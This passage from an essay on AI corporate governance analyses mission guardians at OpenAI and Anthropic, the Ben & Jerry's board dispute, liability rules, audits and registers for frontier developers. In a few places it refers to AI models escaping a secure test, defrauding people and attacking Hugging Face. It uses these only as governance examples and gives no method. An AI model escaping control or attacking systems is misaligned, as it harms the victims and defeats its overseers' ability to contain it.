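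*Self-Driving Corporations?* considers changes that would address outsiders' losses directly. For future companies run entirely by algorithms, it suggests assessing the algorithms in advance, requiring insurance and imposing strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove fault. An alternative is to make stockholders pay for the harm their company does, without limit and in proportion to their holdings. If a company could not pay the last $10 billion of a judgment, an investor with 1% of its shares would owe $100 million. Investors would then have a strong reason to ask about safety before buying. But a state or country that adopted such a rule might lose its companies to one that had not.

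## The case that mission guardians do too little or too much

Corporate law mostly leaves directors to decide how much danger to accept, so it matters who can replace them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, mission guardians choose most or all of the directors. Some critics expect these guardians to give way to people who want profit. Others fear the guardians will use their power recklessly because investors can't vote them out.

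### Why companies drift toward profit

Hart and Zingales believe that many stockholders would accept a lower return to avoid harming other people. Their theory of amoral drift explains how a company with such owners can still cause that harm. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a stockholder who receives a takeover offer weighs the price, the damage the bidder would do, and how much her own decision affects the outcome.

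In the earlier example, a woman with 100 shares gains $200 by selling to a bidder who plans to make the company dirtier. Suppose she dislikes the plan so much that she would pay $5,000 to stop it. If her shares decided the outcome, she would turn the offer down. But if the chance of that is one in a million, refusing is worth half a cent to her, so she takes the $200. When enough owners reason this way the bidder wins, even if most of them wanted a clean company. (She would have no such reason to vote for a dirtier policy at a stockholders' meeting, because nobody pays her for her ballot.)

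Hart and Zingales think that directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price, and that drift can therefore happen even without a bidder. They suggest that a founder who wants to keep a company clean could write clean policies into its charter, hold shares with extra votes, or entrench a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic now has a version of each: its public benefit purpose, the founders' special share and the trust. These would protect it well if hostile bidders were the main danger.

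### Employees and suppliers who also want profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong people. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both private, so a bidder had no large group of small stockholders to win over. But both companies had employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. Such "superstakeholders" helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

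Salaried employees usually want their employer to be fairly cautious, because they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and get nothing extra if it succeeds. A supplier waiting for payment is in a similar position. In an ordinary company, employees and suppliers counterbalance stockholders who like risk. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay with stock instead, which removes that counterbalance. Skilled AI developers also have little reason to fear unemployment.

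A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so a $1 million stake would have grown to nearly $2.8 million. In the days after Altman's dismissal, outside investors had been backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing their own holdings at zero. Microsoft was also a supplier, and much of its investment reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

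The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Many employees may simply have liked Altman, or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves. But the theory can hold even if not everyone was greedy, as long as the people a company can't replace lose more from caution than from risk, which was clearly true of OpenAI's staff that week.

As one remedy, the chapter considers tying employees' stock to safety. Companies already grant "performance share units", which typically deliver more or fewer shares after three years depending on results. An AI company could deliver fewer after an accident. The chapter sees two difficulties. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over pay. A board that is itself drifting would be a poor choice, so the chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. Some dangers may also take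 much longer than three years to appear, and few researchers would accept a job that made them wait decades for their stock.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose an engineer is due $3 million in stock and loses a fifth of it if the company misses a safety target. If rushing out a model raises the share price by 30%, her full award is worth $3.9 million, and she keeps $3.12 million after the penalty. She therefore gains from the rush even if it is certain to make the company miss the target. A harsher penalty would remove that gain but give staff a stronger reason to hide near misses, which aviation tries to encourage people to report.

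The chapter's other remedy is for a company to borrow from people who care about its mission and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. The company would have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" only if it failed to meet its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" would be low-interest debt that converted to stock if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing everyone else's share. Either instrument would impose a financial cost on the people pushing the company away from its mission.

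Lenders would be hard to find. Someone who buys the first kind of bond loses the money when the company behaves well, so the purchase is close to a donation. OpenAI's original donors committed only a small fraction of what Microsoft later agreed to invest. The debt might pay for a safety team, but it seems unlikely to replace stock across a frontier developer. The chapter itself ends by advising citizens who think AI is a serious threat not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

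### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. They examine companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. A company can reward a chief executive for raising profits, but it can't write a similar contract for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended. Fried and Reiter call the guardians "agents without principals" because neither pay nor the fear of dismissal by investors holds them to the mission.

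Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company where they think it first happened. If guardians hurt investors but advanced the mission, Fried and Reiter would accept that the arrangement had worked as intended. Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes, and his and Reiter's account is plainly unsympathetic to the Ben & Jerry's directors.

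### The Ben & Jerry's board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and combined selling ice cream with supporting progressive causes. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their group.

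The agreement gave this board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The directors could, for instance, block a use of the trademark they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff. The board could therefore decide what Ben & Jerry's stood for, but it depended on Unilever's people to carry out its decisions.

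For about two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that closing it would violate the social mission. The directors also more than once considered suing Unilever.

The public break came over Israel. Avi Zinger had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and in territory it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. But Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Zinger could not simply stop serving the settlements. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

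The announcement also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone had held $111 million of the company's stock.

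Unilever overrode the board in June 2022. To settle a lawsuit by Zinger, it gave him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the disputed territory, under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end the sales, but Zinger, who had been making them under license, now owned the business. They sued Unilever and settled that December. In the settlement, as later amended, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking these promises and blocking its political statements.

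By then Unilever had decided to leave the ice-cream business, and in December 2025 it completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, reports that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes the company's charitable grants, later joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped its funding. Magnum maintained that its changes followed the merger agreement and that it remained committed to funding the foundation.

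In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Some claims about control of the company survived. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, whom Cohen considers improperly appointed (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The founders have since explored a deal to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's is not for sale (Reuters, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*).

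### What the directors cost Unilever and their mission

The dispute certainly cost Unilever money, but it is hard to tell how much. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. But the company also published disappointing results the week of the announcement, and early in 2022 it tried and failed to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the poor results and put the immediate fall at almost $10 billion, but neither their figure nor Gioino's is a good estimate of what the guardians cost Unilever.

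They also argue that, after the spin-off, the guardians can never harm Unilever's investors again. That is nearly right, but Marrow reports that Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, so the guardians could still harm its investors through that stake.

On sales in Israel, the directors got the opposite of what they wanted, although they won money for Palestinian farmers. It is less clear whether they protected the mission as a whole. In September 2026 Cohen complained that the brand had shied away from criticizing the Trump administration. A spokesperson pointed to its posts defending mail-in voting and to a new flavour promoted with the slogan "Fudge Fascism", according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). These examples suggest that the brand still speaks out on politics, though a parent company may tolerate some causes and not others.

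Fried and Reiter also contend that the position on Israel was not part of the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone in dairy cows. If they are right, the case is a warning that guardians can change what a mission means, at least as much as a warning that they can defeat it. Investors in an AI company whose mission is "for the benefit of humanity" should probably worry about this more, since almost any cause would fit that mission.

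### OpenAI and Anthropic as further cases

According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's directors repeated the pattern when they dismissed Altman. About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors nearly lost everything. An executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Altman stayed, and most of the directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior researchers known for taking safety seriously, eventually left too. Both started companies that could compete with OpenAI, and Gioino notes that neither founder gave the new company guardians.

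The danger to investors was real but brief, since the share sale at an $80 billion valuation closed about three months later. The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is weaker. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and they allow that the directors may have had other motives. OpenAI set up its safety committee six months after the episode, and that committee can now halt a release. Nobody knows how careful the company would have been if the directors had done nothing.

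People therefore cite the same few days as proof that guardians are too weak and as proof that they are too dangerous. Both can be true, because the directors exercised a legal power that they could not use successfully. Ben & Jerry's directors made a similar mistake when they announced a policy that only Unilever's managers could carry out.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present guardians to try anything similar soon. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less than it once might have, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The foundation also gains when the company does. They think these guardians may well put profit ahead of the mission for now. They worry about the guardians' successors, because Ben & Jerry's quiet directors were eventually replaced by people who fought its owner, which nobody foresaw in 2000.

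They prefer Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss the guardians. Anthropic's trust is also weaker in that, according to the charter they examined, it had no veto over a merger, only a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. Some board decisions could require the votes of 61% of the directors, or the vote of one particular director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, though he acknowledged that nobody has tested this at Anthropic.

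Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity is actually at risk, which is the weakest step in their argument. Before a release, people usually disagree about whether the danger is real. Investors bear the whole cost of a delay but only a small part of any harm to outsiders, so they have a reason to believe the lower estimate of the danger. Anthropic created the trust to counter that incentive. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

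Their paper, from May 2026, also predates Anthropic's stock-market listing, which moved the main power to overrule the trust from ordinary investors to the superstakeholders, the founders and employees together. Employees' votes on this depend largely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so the voters may care less about getting rich than OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### How far the Ben & Jerry's case applies

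Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with the investors' goals. In only two of these, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, were investors unable to remove the guardians at all, and both companies ended up in a public crisis. But Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years with this arrangement before its crisis, and OpenAI went about four after taking on investors. Two crises in a combined 25 years or so give investors reason to be careful, but they are far too few to show how often such boards fail. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail.

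The stakes also differ. The public loses little if a board is wrong about where to sell ice cream. But suppose that guardians at an AI company are right about one warning in five, that stopping a release costs $2 billion, and that releasing a dangerous model does $20 billion of damage. Ignoring the warnings would cost an average of $4 billion per warning, twice as much as heeding them. Society would be better off if the company listened to these guardians, even though they are usually wrong and investors would be right to complain about them.

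This answers the complaint about investors' losses better than the complaint that guardians defeat their own mission. A clumsy attempt to stop a dangerous model could drive out the most careful staff, which would be worse when the stakes are higher. Some disputes at an AI company would also be much like the one at Ben & Jerry's. For instance, directors who refused to sell a model to an army would be taking a political position on which many of their investors and customers disagreed.

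The Ben & Jerry's board can even look like a success at protecting the company's mission. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a student note in an NYU law journal, compares ways of protecting a company's purpose after a change of owner. Van den Hoek found that the board's formal control of its own seats had been "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than contractual promises. Caps on investors' returns, general veto rights and mission statements offered little practical protection.

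Within months of the note, Magnum had emptied those seats by changing the bylaws. The courts may still rule that it had no right to, but the directors have been out of office in the meantime. Even so, control of the seats lasted 25 years, longer than most corporate promises last. Van den Hoek's broader conclusion, that the founders gave up the most when they sold the company, has held up better.

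### Companies that foundations own

Self-appointed boards have a longer record in Europe, where foundations own or control many more companies than in America. The research that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews is mixed to favourable. These companies are relatively profitable, and scholars credit the foundations with resisting short-term pressure or staying committed to their purpose. Some of the data suggest that it helps to keep the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers, so that the managers' commercial aims don't take over. Other studies find that companies do best when foundation directors think of themselves almost as owners.

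Neither AI company fits these findings well. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which is hardly separation. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but the chapter doubts that people with one-year terms will come to feel like owners. (They can serve further terms, so this may be too pessimistic.)

Fried and Reiter object more basically that the guardians in this comparison have little reason to clash with outside investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses a majority of the stockholder-elected directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and it needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research and other causes. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school. Both therefore want roughly what investors want. Patagonia and Bosch have controllers with a social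 purpose but no outside investors.

The objection is good, but it also slightly weakens Fried and Reiter's own case. Novo Nordisk's guardians are no more accountable to investors than Ben & Jerry's were, yet they have not wrecked the company. A lack of accountability apparently does not cause disaster without a conflict over the mission. The European record doesn't show whether such guardians would give up a great deal of money to protect outsiders, because their purposes seldom require it. The OpenAI Foundation is somewhere in between. Its 26% stake gives it a reason to want profit, which makes it less likely to ruin investors but more likely to approve a release it should stop.

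### Whether one design can answer both criticisms

Guardians are more careful with investors' money, and less willing to block a profitable release, when investors have more power to override them. Weakening that power should do the reverse, but the public may gain little, because employees can still leave and a cloud supplier can still stop providing computing power. Investors had no power to override OpenAI's directors in 2023, yet the directors lost the fight over firing Sam Altman in less than a week. Making guardians impossible to remove therefore increases the risk that they do too much without much reducing the risk that they do too little.

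Limiting what guardians can do might work better than making them easier to dismiss. Suppose they could delay a release for 90 days, and investors, founders and employees could not remove them for it. Investors would lose at most 90 days of sales and whatever ground the company lost to rivals. Staff would be much less likely to revolt over a postponed launch than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive. A little evidence for this comes from OpenAI, whose safety committee has twice requested a delay and, according to its chair, met no pushback.

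Fried and Reiter point out that safety questions arise in many AI projects, so guardians could use a series of delays to control much of the business. Some dangers would also take longer to fix than a 90-day delay allows. And a delay at one company does little for the public if a competitor without guardians releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Fried and Reiter expect this to happen unless the whole industry adopts guardians.

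## The case for new law: liability, audits and a special type of company

A law can bind every frontier developer, including those that would never appoint a mission guardian. In December 2023, weeks after Altman's dismissal and return, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (Hinks, 2023) reported the view that AI's risks would inevitably require public governance. Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, uses history to argue for outside rules. Companies have profited from tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol, opioids and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, all of which did great harm. He concludes that a new technology usually needs some new regulation, and that society should be especially wary when its developers ask for trust instead.

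Strine objects to the common corporate-law theory that stockholders profit only after a company has paid everyone with a legitimate claim on it. In practice, companies pay out profits all the time, and stockholders often recover more than they invested from companies that never pay for the damage their products did. He also thinks competition wears down good intentions, much as even the cleanest football players commit fouls by the second half of a badly refereed match.

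His list is a little one-sided, since he chose products that turned out badly. Most of them also caused harm over decades, which gave courts and legislatures time to learn. The history is good evidence that companies will not restrain themselves, but it is weaker evidence about a disaster that unfolds in a week.

Strine's main proposal is strict liability, at least at first. A company whose AI injured someone would have to pay even if the victim could not show carelessness, and not understanding how the system worked would be no defense. Courts might later excuse a company with reliable evidence that its AI was safer than human judgment alone. Strine would also restrict corporate political spending, partly by requiring a large majority of stockholders to approve it, so that companies could not use their investors' money to weaken the rules.

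### What a company expects to lose

Even strict liability deters a company too little once the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth W has probability p of causing harm H. Its owners can't lose more than the company, so their expected loss is p × min(H, W), while society's is p × H.

Suppose W is $1 trillion, H is $10 trillion and p is 0.1%. The owners' expected loss is then $1 billion, and society's is $10 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off but the owners $2 billion worse off.

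The two expected losses are equal whenever H is smaller than W. Limited liability therefore doesn't stop a trillion-dollar company from having to pay for a $50 billion accident, although the difficulty of proving fault may. If victims of the larger disaster could prove carelessness only one time in five, the owners' expected loss from lawsuits would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. This is a good reason to start with strict liability.

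Victims would probably collect much less than the owners lost. Most of an AI company's value lies in profits investors expect it to make later, and a catastrophe could wipe those out before the company paid any claims.

The table shows how other rules would change the $1 billion figure. The amounts are again illustrative. To match the expected harm, a rule would have to raise the total to $10 billion.

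| Rule | Assumption | Expected cost to the company and its owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limited liability | The company itself owns the model | $1 billion |
| The same, with a subsidiary | A subsidiary with only $10 billion owns the model | $10 million |
| Compulsory insurance | $3 trillion of cover on top of the company's own assets, at a fair price | $4 billion |
| Stockholders owe the shortfall | Victims can collect $4 trillion from them | $5 billion |
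| Damages for near misses | A 10% chance of a near miss that costs the company $90 billion | $10 billion |

A subsidiary is the cheapest way for a company to escape liability. Strine would prevent this by passing liability up the chain of ownership to the first business with enough money, human investors and a human governing body. That would restore the $1 billion. If the business at the top could not pay, he would make its individual investors liable.

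That last step is much more drastic. A pension fund whose 0.01% stake was worth $100 million would owe $900 million of the $9 trillion the company could not pay. Wealthy investors would probably sell their shares to people with few assets, from whom victims would find it hard to collect.

Insurance doesn't put investors' savings at risk, but it makes a company more careful only if the insurer charges less when the company reduces its risk. Suppose the company could halve the risk for $1 billion. If the insurer then halved its $3 billion premium, the company would save $1.5 billion on insurance and $500 million on its own expected loss. If the premium stayed the same, the company would save only the $500 million, so it would not spend the $1 billion. The insurer would need to know a great deal about the company's safety work to adjust the premium this way. It would also need to have $3 trillion,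 which is unrealistic. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left aircraft makers, vaccine makers and even day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

A near miss is an incident that did limited damage but could easily have been much worse, as the break-in at Hugging Face arguably was. An advantage of charging extra for near misses is that the company is still solvent when it has to pay. In the table, a 10% chance of paying $90 billion adds the missing $9 billion to the company's expected cost. But a court could set that amount only if it knew the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $900 million, and nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to tell a jury which figure to use. A company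 facing a $90 billion award would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

### Whether developers should pay for their customers' misuse

These sums rest on the assumption that a developer is liable when somebody else uses its model to do harm. Kierans and colleagues think developers should be liable, and point to nuclear operators, who remain liable when they fail to secure their plants and outsiders cause harm as a result.

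Ball prefers to compare AI with the telephone and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if its neglected line starts a fire, but not for what its customers do with the current. Ball argues that almost any human action is a foreseeable use of intelligence, so a developer liable for every foreseeable misuse could be liable for nearly all misuse.

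He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to compensate people. By most estimates only about half the money that American courts award for such injuries reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the country's special scheme for vaccine injuries. Claimants also tend to sue whoever is richest. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whoever was most to blame.

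The practical complaints are stronger than the comparison with the telephone. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and refuse some of them, though it can't once it has published the model for anyone to download. Ball himself lists these controls among the safeguards that only a developer can provide. It seems reasonable to expect a developer that has them to take some care to prevent misuse, even if it should not pay for all the harm misuse causes.

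The two sides agree about liability for accidents that begin inside a developer's own laboratory. In 2025 Ball described a hypothetical OpenAI model that escaped a secure test and began defrauding people online, and he thought OpenAI should probably be liable. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 began in much the same way, so his proposed protection from liability would not have covered OpenAI.

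Kierans and colleagues, one of whom worked at Hugging Face, also propose some protection for careful developers. A federal body would certify companies that met its safety standards, and the law would cap their liability, as it does for nuclear operators. Independent auditors would check the companies' work, as auditors do for aircraft software. For every major model, developers would write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They would also have to report any unexpected abilities that appear during training and set up independent safety boards with the power to halt development.

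Developers would have to produce more documentation and work more slowly at first, as Kierans and colleagues concede, and the cap would limit what victims could recover. In the earlier example, a cap of $100 billion would cut the company's expected liability from $1 billion to $100 million. Certification would then have to make up for the company's weaker incentive to avoid harm. If it reduced the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02%, society's expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, and the public would be better off. But if certification became the sort of paperwork that Japan's nuclear industry produced before Fukushima, the public would have given up its claims above the cap without becoming any safer.

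Some of this pressure may exist without a new statute. In its voluntary risk framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that developers plan how to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court could treat the lack of such a plan as negligence, especially at a company that has publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks. That is plausible, but a victim would still have to show that the missing plan caused the harm.

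### Auditors and boards that the law would require

Liability encourages a company to look for dangers but doesn't specify how. Other proposals would change who looks for them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends a team of employees who check whether the company's risk management works and who report to the board instead of to senior managers. Most listed companies already have such a team. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimates of how large risks are.

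At an AI developer, the audit team could ask why the company had tested for some dangerous abilities and not others. It could hire outsiders to attack the company's security. It could check whether managers were keeping the company's promises to pause work when safeguards were inadequate. A pause is expensive, so those who decide on one have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. Employees who feared retaliation could take their concerns to the audit team, which could pass them to the board.

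Audits would help warnings reach the board, which the oversight duty does not guarantee. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor might have bypassed the managers and reported it to the board, though a team that reviewed testing once a quarter would probably have arrived too late.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. Few people understand both auditing and AI. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors, so a company needs outside auditors as well. Audits also take time. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He says internal audit is in developers' own interest but does not expect them all to adopt it voluntarily. He suggests that regulation may eventually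 have to require it, as it does in banking.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) want state corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee made up of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board and order periodic audits of how well managers followed them. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees of public companies.

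They admit that this would burden start-ups that need all their money to build models. A frontier developer could easily afford three more directors, but a company of ten people might struggle to recruit them. Strine also wants a specialized committee, because audit committees already have enough to do with the accounts. He gives the example of Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001. Its respectable directors apparently did not realize that its protection against a fall in its share price consisted almost entirely of its own shares. Expert directors are more likely to ask what such protection consists of. But Fan and Nguyen intend the committee to serve stockholders, so its members could understand a danger to the public and still have no duty to put the public first.

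In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a note in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, Carter (2026) goes further and proposes that Delaware create a new legal form, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". Carter thinks voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's trust will not withstand the commercial pressure on AI companies. Under this form, one board would manage the company and a separate one would oversee its technology. The company would have to pass checkpoints as it developed a system, and the statute would make its safety duties enforceable.

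The idea comes from Germany, where large companies have a management board and a supervisory board, and nobody may sit on both. Compulsory separation would end the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, and fixed checkpoints would settle whether a release has to wait for the overseers' approval. The drawbacks would be slower development and the need for a second board with enough staff to understand what the first was doing.

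Copying the German system would not necessarily protect outsiders, however. In Germany, stockholders elect members of the supervisory board, and at the largest companies employees choose up to half of them. Critics expect these same groups to push AI companies toward profit. An oversight board could represent the public only if someone other than investors and staff with valuable shares chose its members.

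Companies could also avoid a state's new requirements by reincorporating elsewhere, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, wherever it does business. If only Delaware required a second board, a developer could reincorporate in Nevada and keep the same offices, engineers and customers. The directors and stockholders would normally have to approve the move. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse, but a founder who controlled both votes at another company could move it at will. Companies with the fewest internal checks could therefore avoid new ones most easily.

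A federal requirement would stop companies from avoiding the rules by moving between states. Strine also worries about moves between countries, because small tax havens might sell AI companies and their investors immunity from liability. He wants the wealthy democracies of the OECD to agree not to compete in this way, and to look through any shell company to the people who own it. Rules about damages and sales are harder to avoid, since they usually depend on where the harm or the sale takes place.

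### Regulators who know less than developers

An outside regulator would start out knowing much less than the companies it supervised. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains why this gap is unusual in AI. A government laboratory can buy a car, crash it and use public physics to understand the result. But AI developers keep their training methods secret, no established science predicts what a larger model will be able to do, and universities can't afford to build one to study.

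Hadfield, the law professor whom Anthropic consulted about its trust, would therefore start with a register. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, the size of their most advanced models, the data they had used, the tests they had run, and the abilities and dangers they knew of. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register. She first proposed this in July 2023 with Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became one of Anthropic's trustees.

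Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do for failing to check that someone is allowed to work. Sellers, including foreign ones, would then have a commercial reason to register. The government could also stop businesses from using a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield expects the burden on developers to be light. Buyers might need software that checked a model's status every time they used it, and the government would have to hire people who could understand what developers told them.

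A model might be hard to suspend once thousands of businesses depended on it. The register would cover models that developers wanted to deploy, so it might have missed the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing. Hadfield proposes a second register that would link each AI agent to a person or company that victims could sue. That would help with ordinary commerce, but an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to carry valid identification.

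Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" to settle how safe a model has to be, which a register would not do. An elected government would decide how much risk is acceptable by setting a required outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. It would then license several private regulators, which would compete to find the best tests and safeguards for achieving that outcome. Each developer would have to choose one of these regulators.

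Ball's plan builds on this one but makes joining optional. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set standards and audit their client companies every year. Companies that passed could not be sued over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball prefers this to a single government agency partly because lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals threatened by AI could all lobby one agency to hold the technology back. He also doubts that Congress would fund an agency properly. The office that enforces America's controls on chip exports has lacked money and modern computers even though both parties support its work.

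Developers will be tempted to choose the most lenient private regulator. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored its clients' failures, and every company that body had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax regulators. But the commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

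The government would also struggle to tell from results which regulators were lax. A regulator that oversees 50 releases, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, has a 95% chance of a clean record. One that cut the risk to 0.01% per release would have a 99.5% chance, so the two would probably look the same for years. The government would have to judge them by near misses and its own tests, which again requires the expertise it lacks.

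Ball's plan also depends on the lawsuits he criticizes, because the threat of them gives developers a reason to accept inspections. A developer that expected to pay $500 million a year over misuse would accept inspections that cost $50 million to avoid that liability, but one that expected to pay $20 million would not. Strict liability and private regulation therefore work better together than their supporters' disagreements suggest. But a developer that expected to win its cases could still stay out of Ball's system, whereas Hadfield's version would bind everyone.

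### Rivals in other countries

Ball also worries that liability could hurt American developers in their competition with China. He thinks one bad court ruling could set them back by well over a month, at a time when "every month matters". Kierans and colleagues reply that clear rules help an industry by making its legal risks predictable, but accept that safety requirements have held back some innovation in nuclear power.

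The risk that a new rule would help rivals depends on which companies it covers. A special company form would burden only companies that incorporated under it. Hadfield's register would cover any model that American businesses wanted to use, whether Chinese or American. It would not cover a model that a foreign developer used only at home, and Strine points out that dangerous AI can do harm anywhere, wherever its maker is based. He therefore wants the EU, the United States and other OECD countries to act together, and hopes the EU's AI Act will draw others toward similar rules. Ball sees no path to a global system at present and would rather build an American one that other countries could copy.

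A law that binds only one country's companies could still be worth having. Suppose it cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02% for each of four American releases, a total reduction of about 0.32 percentage points. The overall risk would rise only if the law also caused more than three extra releases abroad, each with a 0.1% risk. But this calculation covers only catastrophes, and Ball also worries about which country leads in a technology that its adversaries might use as a weapon.

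## Whether outside law and social norms have caught up since 2023

When Anthropic made its argument in September 2023, no American state had a safety law for frontier developers, and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. By December 2026, California had such a law in force, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that apply from 1 January 2027, and the European Commission could fine developers a share of their worldwide revenue. Most of these rules require companies to disclose how they address risks, but few give anyone the power to stop a release.

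### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

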